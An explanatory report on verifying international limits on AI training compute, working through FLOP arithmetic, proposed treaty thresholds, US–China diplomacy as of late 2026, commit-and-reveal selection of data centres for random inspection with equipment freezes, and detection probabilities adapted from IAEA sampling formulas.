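# Random Inspections and Temporary Equipment Freezes for Verifying Limits on AI Training

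## Limits on AI training and why they need checking

Random inspection with a temporary equipment freeze is a way to check whether states or companies are keeping to an agreed limit on the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each party submits a declaration, a formal list of its data centres, their equipment and the equipment's permitted uses. Inspectors choose a fixed share of the listed data centres at random and tell the operator only shortly before they arrive. They forbid anyone to move, alter or use the selected equipment until they have examined it. Inspectors see only a small part of the hardware in any given month, but a party that cannot predict which data centres they will choose is expected to find cheating too risky.

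The limits the parties agree on would determine what inspectors have to look for, and those limits depend on how developers build AI models.

### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that turns data into a working AI model. The model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI. At each step of a run, the chips process a batch of text or other data, compute how far the model's output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

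The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, one operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on a chip. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the data pass forward through the model, and working out the corrections costs about twice that, which gives six. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text would take about 10^26 FLOP. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and N then counts only the active part.)

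FLOP measures the amount of work, not the speed, so the same run can take a year on a small cluster of chips or a month on a large one. Large runs use accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. One accelerator performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 7,900 years for 10^26 FLOP, so developers split a large run over thousands of them. These chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers put them close together in data centres with fast links and enough power and cooling. This concentration makes outside checks conceivable. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, needs thousands of them.

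### What an agreement can limit

A limit on the size of a training run caps its total FLOP. Total FLOP tracks capability fairly well, since developers have generally made models more capable by using more computation to train them. But it is hard to check, because it builds up over weeks, possibly across several sites, and no instrument displays it. A developer can also stop a run, save the weights and resume elsewhere, so the agreement has to specify whether the resumed training counts towards the same total.

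A limit on the number of chips is easier to check, because inspectors can count hardware on the day they visit, but it is also cruder. A developer can keep computing for years with the permitted chips, and a cap low enough to prevent large training runs also removes capacity for harmless work, since the same chips run finished models for users (inference).

Parties can instead ban certain uses, such as research into more powerful training methods or military decisions made without a human. One computation may then be allowed and another banned, even if both are the same size and run on the same chips. Inspectors would need evidence of what the computations do, and telling training from other uses is itself difficult.

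Scher and colleagues combine all of these in one draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold"). Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The coalition would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (hardware with the computing power of 16 H100s) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

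At a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 16 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the Strict Threshold. An owner who stays within the chip allowance could therefore break the rule on approval, but could hardly complete a prohibited run in a useful time.

These thresholds are low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would have ruled out both. They defend the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting a threshold too high could do immense harm. They also concede that any fixed threshold becomes less protective as algorithms and data improve, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in some later year will be more capable than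 one trained with the same amount today. Their bans on certain research are meant to address this problem. A coalition would probably find it harder to enforce such bans than to find thousands of expensive chips, since developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and a little hardware.

### Why a declaration is not enough

A party could declare that it has no run above the limit, but a false declaration is easy to make and the reward for one may be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, a secret run of a few months could change which country is ahead, and each government would know that the other could gain from one.

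Honest parties also have a problem, because others cannot tell a true declaration from a false one. If a party cannot show that it is complying, its rival may start a secret project as insurance, and the agreement may fail even though neither side intended to break it. Scher and colleagues therefore assume a low-trust environment in which every party will want to verify compliance for itself, and they specifically provide for independent verification by the United States and China.

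Declarations are still useful because they give inspectors a list to draw from and make any large undeclared cluster evidence of a breach. Random inspections can catch a party that misstates what it does at a listed facility, but they will never select a facility that was left off the list. Other governments have to find unlisted facilities by other means, which Scher and colleagues say include supply-chain tracking, monitoring of power consumption, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

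Verification could also leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A government that regards its AI industry as a strategic asset may consider inspectors in its data centers more dangerous than an unverified promise. Any scheme has to reveal enough to convince a rival that the limits are being followed, without revealing the information the rival most wants.

### The diplomatic situation in December 2026

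As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on the computation used for AI training. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for an agreement like the one they proposed did not yet exist. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence".

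The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue that month as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both a day later. The passages from the two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) both describe an exchange of views on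 risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on training or on chips.

The agenda had not moved towards such limits by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a reporter asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (in Czech).

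The most specific result of the meeting concerned military use. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is in effect an unwritten ban on one use of AI and does not limit the size of training runs.

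The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, but China has not agreed to these limits. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under American licences, Bessent said in the CNBC interview. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls may slow a rival, but they do not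 limit what the United States itself may train, and they do not give the two countries the right to inspect each other, which a shared limit would require. The wider groupings around the two powers do not provide that right either. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is a non-binding political declaration, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

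### A reference case for the calculations

No agreement is in force, so any calculation about inspections has to assume a hypothetical one. The following example uses invented numbers for both the treaty and the stock of hardware.

The parties have declared 100 data centres, called facilities, for inspection. Each facility holds 10,000 H100-class accelerators in 100 units of 100. A unit is the smallest set of equipment that inspectors freeze and examine together, such as a rack or a group of racks. The declaration covers one million accelerators in 10,000 units. The agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors draw five facilities at random each month, a monthly inspection rate of 5%.

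Each accelerator has a speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and training puts 40% of that speed to use. (Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another.) Both figures are round assumptions. The time to reach the limit is the limit divided by the combined useful speed:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

Ten perfectly linked facilities would take a tenth of that, about 29 days. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in a cost estimate for a newer Nvidia chip, one facility would need about 230 days. The table also applies the 40% assumption to the thresholds in their draft.

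| Hardware in use | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 accelerators | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| One unit (100) | 3 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| One facility (10,000) | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| Ten linked facilities (100,000) | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A monthly draw works better with a high limit than with a low one. One facility could pass MIRI's Strict Threshold in about three days and return to permitted work long before the next draw. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, and occasional visits would be a poor substitute with a threshold as low as theirs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy even ten facilities for about a month, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of arriving while it is still in progress.

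The 29-day estimate assumes perfect links between sites. Accelerators at distant sites exchange data over much slower connections than those within a building, so a real run across ten facilities would probably take longer. The assumption favours the violator, which makes it suitable for testing an inspection scheme.

A facility-month, meaning one facility used for a violation for one month, is a convenient unit for comparing such plans. On these assumptions, a facility-month yields about 10^25 FLOP, and the forbidden run takes nearly ten facility-months. The violator can use one facility for almost ten months, ten facilities for one month, or something in between.

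## The inspection design from declaration to release

Each of the five monthly visits in the reference case follows the same steps, beginning with the declaration that puts the facility on the list and ending when the operator gets its equipment back or the two sides enter a dispute. The procedure combines parts that researchers have mostly proposed separately, and a real treaty would have to settle many of its details.

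### One inspection, step by step

In an agreement between two rival powers, each government inspects the other's facilities, either with its own staff or through an agency that both control. The table shows one workable way to divide the tasks. The host is the government on whose territory the facility stands, and the operator is the company or agency that runs it.

| Step | Who acts | What goes on record | What counts as refusal |
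|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Host and operators | Sites, units, chip serial numbers, permitted uses | Filing no list, or barring checks of it |
| Draw | Both governments | Commitments, revealed numbers, result | Withholding a number after committing to it |
| Notice | Inspecting government | Time of the message and of the reply | Failing to acknowledge the message in time |
| Freeze | Operator, later the inspectors | Location, cabling and power state of each unit | Moving, altering or using frozen equipment |
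| Access | Host | Arrival time, team members, people and goods leaving | Keeping the team out past the deadline |
| Examination | Inspectors, with the operator's staff | Each check and its result | Withholding a unit or record that the treaty covers |
| Release or dispute | Both governments | Signed release, or each side's account | Restarting a unit without a release |

Both governments have to close their lists before a draw. Otherwise a violator could wait for the result and then claim that the selected facility shut last week or that its chips have moved. After the closing date, operators report every transfer of equipment so that inspectors can track units that have moved.

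Suppose the treaty allows 24 hours between notice and the inspectors' arrival. That is the limit for inspections of suspected sites in *Article X* of a version of MIRI's draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a MIRI book. During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave it. The same rule in a random inspection would make it hard to carry chips or drives out of the building, but it would not stop anyone from deleting files inside. The freeze is meant to prevent such deletion. It starts at the moment of notice, and inspectors need some way to tell afterwards whether the operator obeyed it.

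The treaty also has to specify how much equipment to freeze. If the notice named particular units, the rest of the facility could keep running, but the operator would know which units to clear of evidence. If it named only the facility, the operator could not tell which units inspectors would examine, but all 10,000 accelerators would have to stop. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the whole facility at notice and draw the units to inspect in a second draw when inspectors arrive. If that draw selects ten of the 100 units, the other 90 can resume operation the same day.

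A host could also obstruct an inspection by objecting to the inspectors. Under Article X, the inspected party and the party requesting the inspection must both approve the team, and the treaty's inspectorate works with governments to keep lists of approved inspectors. Random inspections would need such lists even more, because there would be several every month.

An operator may have an honest reason to keep inspectors waiting, such as a storm or a fire alarm. Delay helps a violator in an ordinary inspection, but during a freeze it also costs the operator money, because the accelerators earn nothing until the inspectors finish. A violator hiding an illegal run might still accept that loss, so the treaty needs a deadline after which any delay counts as refusal. It should also limit the inspectors' time, because a slow examination would let one government shut down part of its rival's industry.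 For example, the freeze could end automatically after two weeks unless the inspectors have filed a specific objection.

A failed check does not always indicate cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about electronic monitoring, distinguishes between outcomes in a way that would also suit a frozen unit. An operator that cannot produce a record it previously committed to has failed outright. If repeating a computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides investigate.

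The same draft warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if governments treat every technical bug as a deliberate violation. But detection is a weaker deterrent if a violator can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction. The proposed remedy is a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can tell whether the anomaly came from error or malice. The draft does not specify what this investigation would involve, which it treats as partly a political question. In the freeze design, the disputed unit would stay frozen during the investigation while the rest of the facility kept working.

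### A draw that neither government controls

If one government ran the draw alone, the other would have no reason to believe that it was random. A shared agency could run it, but then both would have to trust the agency. A commit-and-reveal protocol avoids this. In the simplest version, the facilities have numbers from 0 to 99 and the governments select one of them as follows:

1. Each government secretly picks a random number from 0 to 99. Say the first picks 37 and the second picks 85.
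2. Each sends the other a commitment, a coded string that fixes its number without disclosing it.
3. When both commitments have arrived, each government reveals its number.
4. Each checks that the other's number matches the commitment.
5. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. Since 37 + 85 = 122, inspectors go to facility 22.

If *a* and *b* are the two numbers, the selected facility is

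*s* = (*a* + *b*) mod 100

where "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. For any fixed *b*, the hundred possible values of *a* lead to a hundred different facilities. If the first government picks *a* at random, each facility therefore has a 1% chance, whatever the second government does. The same holds the other way round, so each government only has to trust its own random numbers.

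This works only if neither government can see the other's number before choosing its own. If the second government knew that *a* was 37 and wanted to send inspectors to facility 5, it would pick 68. The commitments prevent this. To make one, a government runs its number through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, or find a second text that gives the same string.

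Each government adds a long random string to its number before hashing it. Without the string, the rival could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched. The hashed text should also contain the government's name and the date of the draw. Otherwise the second government could copy the first one's commitment, wait for the first to reveal, and then reveal the same number and string. The sum of the two numbers would then always be even, so inspectors could never visit an odd-numbered facility.

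The governments can repeat the procedure until they have selected five different facilities. Alternatively, each government can commit to one long string of random bits. They then combine the strings with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. A public program uses the result to shuffle the list of facilities, and inspectors visit the first five.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a coin-flip protocol of this kind for a different purpose. The paper's device sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and overwrites certain fields in the network traffic with random values, so that nobody can hide messages there. To generate these values, a device belonging to the operator and one belonging to the inspecting side each commit to values, then reveal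 and combine them, for example with XOR. The devices can commit to a list of values in advance and use them strictly in order. Governments could do the same, committing in January to all twelve of the year's draws.

### If one side refuses to reveal

One government has to reveal its number last, and by then it knows the result. If it does not like the result, it can claim a technical problem and ask for a new draw. Suppose that government is using ten of the 100 facilities for a violation. A draw of five facilities will include at least one of those ten about 42% of the time. If the government can reject one draw, inspectors reach one of the ten only when both draws include one, which happens about 17% of the time. If it can reject two, the chance falls to about 7%.

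The treaty should therefore never grant a new draw because a government refuses to reveal its number. It can require a separate draw for each government's facilities and make the inspected government reveal its number first. If one side owns 60 facilities and the other 40, inspectors visit three of the first side's each month and two of the other's. A government that withholds its number counts as having refused inspection, and its rival may choose which facilities to inspect. That is normally worse for a violator than a random draw, because the rival can choose the facilities it finds most suspicious.

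The inspecting government then reveals its number last, and it too must have nothing to gain from withholding it. If it does not reveal the number by the end of the month, it loses that month's inspections. It could still skip a draw that selected uninteresting facilities, but it could not replace them with better ones.

This order also lets the inspecting government wait to reveal its number until its teams are ready to travel, because the inspected government cannot work out the result until it sees that number. The last reveal then serves as notice of the inspection.

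A lost file or a broken line could look the same as a refusal. Each side might deposit a sealed copy of its number with a third country, which would open it only after a missed deadline. Both sides would have to trust the third country not to open it early.

### How random inspection differs from other kinds

| Kind of inspection | How the site is chosen | When the operator knows | Main weakness |
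|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Agreed calendar | Weeks or months ahead | A violator can pause for the visit |
| Challenge | Suspicion about the site | Hours or days ahead | Someone needs evidence first |
| Permanent inspectors | Every covered site | Always | Inspectors may learn too many secrets |
| Continuous electronic monitoring | Every covered site | Always | Each side has to rely on the devices |
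| Random with a freeze | Draw from the declared list | Hours ahead | Inspectors miss most sites in any month |

Scheduled visits are most useful for checking things that change slowly, such as the number of chips in a building. They are much less useful for detecting a forbidden training run, because the operator can pause it and show inspectors permitted work until they leave.

Challenge inspections are based on suspicion. Under Article X, the treaty's governing council considers a government's request or an analysis by the inspectorate's staff, and must approve a visit by majority vote. These inspections can target any suspected site, including an undeclared data centre, which a random draw cannot reach. But every request amounts to an accusation, and the evidence may come from a source that a government does not want to expose. Random inspections require neither an accusation nor evidence.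 The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, although the council can change the limit by majority vote. In the reference case, a government with 60 facilities would receive 36 random inspections a year, so the parties would have to accept these as routine.

Permanent inspectors leave a violator no time between visits to cheat unobserved. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes the most far-reaching version, whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access, could question employees, and could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI systems to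 search it for possible violations.

This kind of access could support much more specific rules than a cap on total FLOP. For instance, inspectors could see whether AI systems are doing AI research on their own, or which skills a company is adding to a model after its main training run. But each country's inspectors would also see the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because secrets already leak when employees move between companies and when foreign governments bribe insiders or break into networks.

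That reply seems stronger for research ideas than for military work. A spy has to find the valuable material and get it out undetected, whereas a resident inspector would have permission to read it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. A government would probably not let a rival read the logs of such work, but it might more readily accept a short visit to examine a few frozen racks if it exposed little of their contents.

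Continuous electronic monitoring replaces most inspection visits with instruments. In the system overview's design, devices on the network cables hash all traffic, and the inspecting side receives only the hashes. It can later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure computer, which checks the data without revealing it to the inspecting side. People would still guard the site and inspect parts of the monitoring hardware at random. The random freeze design needs less equipment in place beforehand but leaves longer gaps between checks.

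### What published proposals include

The choice of sites depends on what inspectors are meant to look for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, three of which require a country to admit inspectors: data centre inspections, chip factory inspections and AI developer inspections. Data centre inspections can reveal a facility's size, but according to the paper, inspectors will probably also need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run. Choosing sites at random does not remove that need, because inspectors at the right facility still have to find evidence there.

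Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator could spread a large run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues likewise assume that developers will be able to train across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Using many small sites would make the random design more expensive. If the reference case's million accelerators stood in sites of 5,000, the list would have 200 facilities and a 5% inspection rate would mean ten visits a month.

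*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents as a recommendation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. The auditors would mainly check that monitoring equipment is in place and has not been tampered with. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a further 1.5% stayed hidden in the reference case, the violator would have about 15,000 accelerators that no draw could select. On the same assumptions as before, those accelerators would complete the forbidden run in just over six months.

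In MIRI's draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* provides for continuous on-site verification at every declared group of chips, so inspectors do not need to select sites at random. The inspectorate may adapt its methods to how likely the chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. A random design could also treat sites differently, by giving some a higher chance of selection, but the parties would then have to negotiate who counts as more suspicious.

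The proposals also differ in how much they rely on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready yet. Harack and colleagues rely more on hardware that would take a few years to develop and install, and on a shared data centre where both sides can run checks without exposing secrets. Random inspection with a freeze is closer to the first approach, so governments could probably start it sooner, but they would have to let foreigners into their data centres.

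Better equipment would not remove the need for trust either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that Plan A's verification is "trustless". Governments would still have to trust the declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and to believe that the other side will not use inspections for spying. The objection applies equally to a random draw. Commit-and-reveal removes the need to trust whoever selects the facilities, but governments would still need the kinds of trust Friedman lists.

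Several proposals provide for shutting down AI chips, though for different reasons. Under Article VII, operators must switch off AI hardware whenever the inspectorate decides that its own verification methods cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors or approved devices then confirm that the hardware stays off. Plan A's chips would eventually have software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Whole-lab inspectors would mostly observe, but they could check that a company's own kill switches work.

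None of these is a freeze that begins when a facility is randomly selected and ends when inspectors have examined the equipment. No published proposal seems to combine random selection of a fixed share of facilities with such a freeze, although one may exist. This may be because MIRI's draft, Plan A and whole-lab inspection all aim for constant oversight of the sites they cover, so they have little need to choose among those sites at random.

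## How many facilities must be inspected

Inspectors in the reference case visit five of 100 facilities a month. Whether five is enough depends on how likely they are to reach a facility that is breaking the agreement, which can be calculated with elementary probability. The results below for the reference case are this report's own calculations, checked against published formulas from nuclear inspection and chip monitoring.

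To simplify, the calculation first assumes that all facilities are the same size, that an inspection of a violating facility always finds the violation, and that an unfinished training run already counts as a violation. The third assumption holds only if the treaty requires operators to declare large runs before starting them. Without that rule, inspectors who arrive in the third month of a ten-month run could not call it a violation, because it would still be well below the limit of 10^26 FLOP, which it passes only at the end.

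### The chance of a hit in one draw

Suppose the list has N facilities, M of them are violating, and inspectors draw n different ones. The number of ways to choose n facilities out of N is

C(N, n) = N! ÷ (n! × (N − n)!)

where N! means N × (N − 1) × ... × 1. All these draws are equally likely. A draw misses the violation only if all n facilities come from the N − M compliant ones, which can happen in C(N − M, n) ways. The chance of drawing at least one violating facility is therefore

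P = 1 − C(N − M, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If ten of the 100 facilities are violating the limits, 43,949,268 of the 75,287,520 possible draws of five (58%) contain only compliant facilities. Inspectors therefore have a 42% chance of selecting at least one violating facility.

Multiplying the chances of a miss one pick at a time gives the same result. The first pick misses with probability 90/100, the second with 89/99, and so on down to 86/96. The probability falls because each compliant facility that inspectors pick leaves a slightly higher share of violating ones on the list.

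Drawing separately for each government hardly changes this. If all ten violating facilities belong to the government with 60 facilities, and inspectors draw three of those 60, the chance of drawing at least one violating facility is 43%.

### The chance over several draws

With a single violating facility, the formula reduces to n ÷ N. This is the inspection rate, f, which is 5% in the reference case. The facility escapes one draw with probability 1 − f. All facilities go back on the list each month, so the draws are independent, and the facility escapes T of them with probability (1 − f)^T. The chance that inspectors visit it at least once is

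P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If a violation lasts ten months in one facility, there are ten draws, each with a 5% chance of selecting that facility. The chance of catching the violation is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Adding the ten chances would give 50%, which is too high because it counts repeat visits, although one visit is enough to catch the violation. The chance that inspectors visit the facility more than once is about 9%.

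If M facilities violate the limits for T months, the probability that inspectors miss all of them is the probability of missing them all in one monthly draw, raised to the power T. For example, if five facilities violate the limits for two months, inspectors have a 41% chance of detecting at least one.

### Why facility-months matter

All three plans use ten facility-months, and the detection probability is nearly the same for each. This is because every facility-month has the same 5% chance of a visit, however the violator arranges them. Ten facility-months lead to 0.5 visits on average. If V is the number of facility-months, then approximately

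P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^V

The wide, short plan is slightly worse for the violator (42% against 40%) because inspectors never pick the same facility twice in one draw, so they waste fewer visits.

The size of a training run determines how many facility-months it takes, so a violator cannot reduce that number much. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about one facility-month, and inspectors visiting five facilities a month would catch it only 5% of the time. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 100 facility-months, and they would catch it 99% of the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the same point about chips, that random sampling quickly finds non-compliant chips if there are many of them and the compliant ones are not vastly more numerous.

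The table gives the detection probability at other inspection rates, calculated for the reference case.

| Facilities drawn per month | One facility for ten months | Ten facilities for one month | One facility, caught within five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 42% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 41% |
| 20 | 89% | 90% | 67% |
| 30 | 97% | 98% | 83% |

Reaching a detection probability of about 90% requires inspecting roughly 20 facilities a month under either plan. That is 240 visits a year instead of 60, so the parties would pay for four times as many inspections to slightly more than double the detection probability. Inspecting another ten facilities a month would add only seven or eight percentage points.

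A fixed inspection rate also requires more visits as the industry grows. If the parties doubled their hardware to 200 facilities and kept the same limit, the forbidden run would still take ten facility-months, and inspectors would need about 40 visits a month for a 90% chance of detecting it. Faster chips are a bigger problem for inspectors because a run then takes fewer facility-months, so they have to inspect a larger share of facilities each month.

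### The formula nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem. Its inspectors cannot measure every container in a store, so they measure a random sample. The IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula for the sample size in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items, and β is the agency's accepted chance of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to obtain a goal amount of material. Inspectors find D by dividing the goal amount by the average amount per item and rounding up.

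In a technical manual on safeguards statistics, the IAEA (1982) considers a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Diverting 1,500 kg would empty 75 of them. To detect this with 95% probability, inspectors would need to check 470 containers, or about 4% of the total.

Rearranging the formula gives 1 − β = 1 − (1 − n/N)^D, which is the facility-month formula with D in place of V. An emptied container in a nuclear store therefore corresponds to a facility-month of illegal computing. For ten violating facilities out of 100 and a detection probability of 90%, the formula gives 21 visits, while the exact calculation gives 20.

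The difference arises because the formula slightly underestimates the benefit of never picking the same item twice. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that an exact calculation never saves more than three samples in the cases relevant to safeguards. Saving three measurements may not matter much in a store with thousands of containers, but saving three data centre visits a month would, so a treaty on AI training should use the exact calculation.

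The IAEA commonly uses low, medium and high verification levels, with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. Meeting these targets for a violation that uses one facility for ten months would take 3, 7 and 21 visits a month. Five visits a month falls between the low and medium levels.

### Catching a violation in time

The 40% chance of detection over ten months includes detections as late as the tenth month, when the forbidden model is almost complete. The chance that at least one of the five draws in the first five months selects the violating facility is only 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Inspectors catch another 17% of ten-month violations in the second five months and miss 60% entirely.

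Late detection may still lead to penalties, but it may not undo the violator's advantage. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer chips. Halfway through training, an operator in the reference case has done about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and can try to save the weights and continue elsewhere.

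Detecting violations sooner requires more inspections. For a 90% chance of catching a one-facility violation within five months, inspectors would have to visit 37 of the 100 facilities each month, compared with 21 for the same chance within ten months. A violation spread across ten facilities lasts only a month, so inspectors get just one random draw in which to catch it while the run is in progress.

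*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers a related problem, detecting exported chips that have been moved to unauthorised places. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. The reference case, which also has a million chips, would need 40 visits a month to meet the same standard. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, because 70 visits a month would be enough if the chips were spread equally across about 180 sites instead of 100.

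IAPS estimates that inspections for missing chips would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per inspection. Freezing a data centre and examining its equipment would probably cost much more, because the accelerators would stand idle and the inspectors would have to look for more than missing chips.

### When an examination misses the violation

Inspectors can visit the right facility and still find nothing. To detect a defective item, they must select it, and their measurement must then show that it is defective. The IAEA therefore separates the chance of the first step, called the selection probability, from the chance of the second, called the identification probability.

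Suppose each examination of a violating facility finds the violation with probability q, independently of earlier examinations. A single facility then has a chance of f × q of being caught in any month, and over T months

P = 1 − (1 − fq)^T

If an examination works only half the time (q = 1/2), the monthly chance falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching a ten-month violation falls from 40% to 22%. With 20 visits a month, the ten-month chance falls from 89% to 65%. To get back to about 90%, inspectors would have to visit 41 facilities a month, about twice as many.

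The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. A violator with a good way of hiding a run will use it every time, and a method that defeats one inspection team will probably defeat the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method defeats every examination and a 50% chance that it defeats none. Five visits a month would then catch a one-facility violation 20% of the time, only slightly less than before. But 20 visits would catch it only 45% of the time, and no number of visits could raise the chance above 50%. At high inspection rates, better examinations improve detection more than additional visits do.

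*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Checking serial numbers alone could have missed the replicas, no matter how many the inspectors sampled. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

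Examinations can also produce false alarms, which are not included in the formulas. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm low, for example at 1%. If inspectors examine 20 units at each of five facilities a month, they examine 1,200 units a year. With a 1% chance per unit, they would raise about 12 false alarms a year, or about 48 if they visited 20 facilities a month. Each false alarm would leave equipment frozen while the two sides worked out what had happened.

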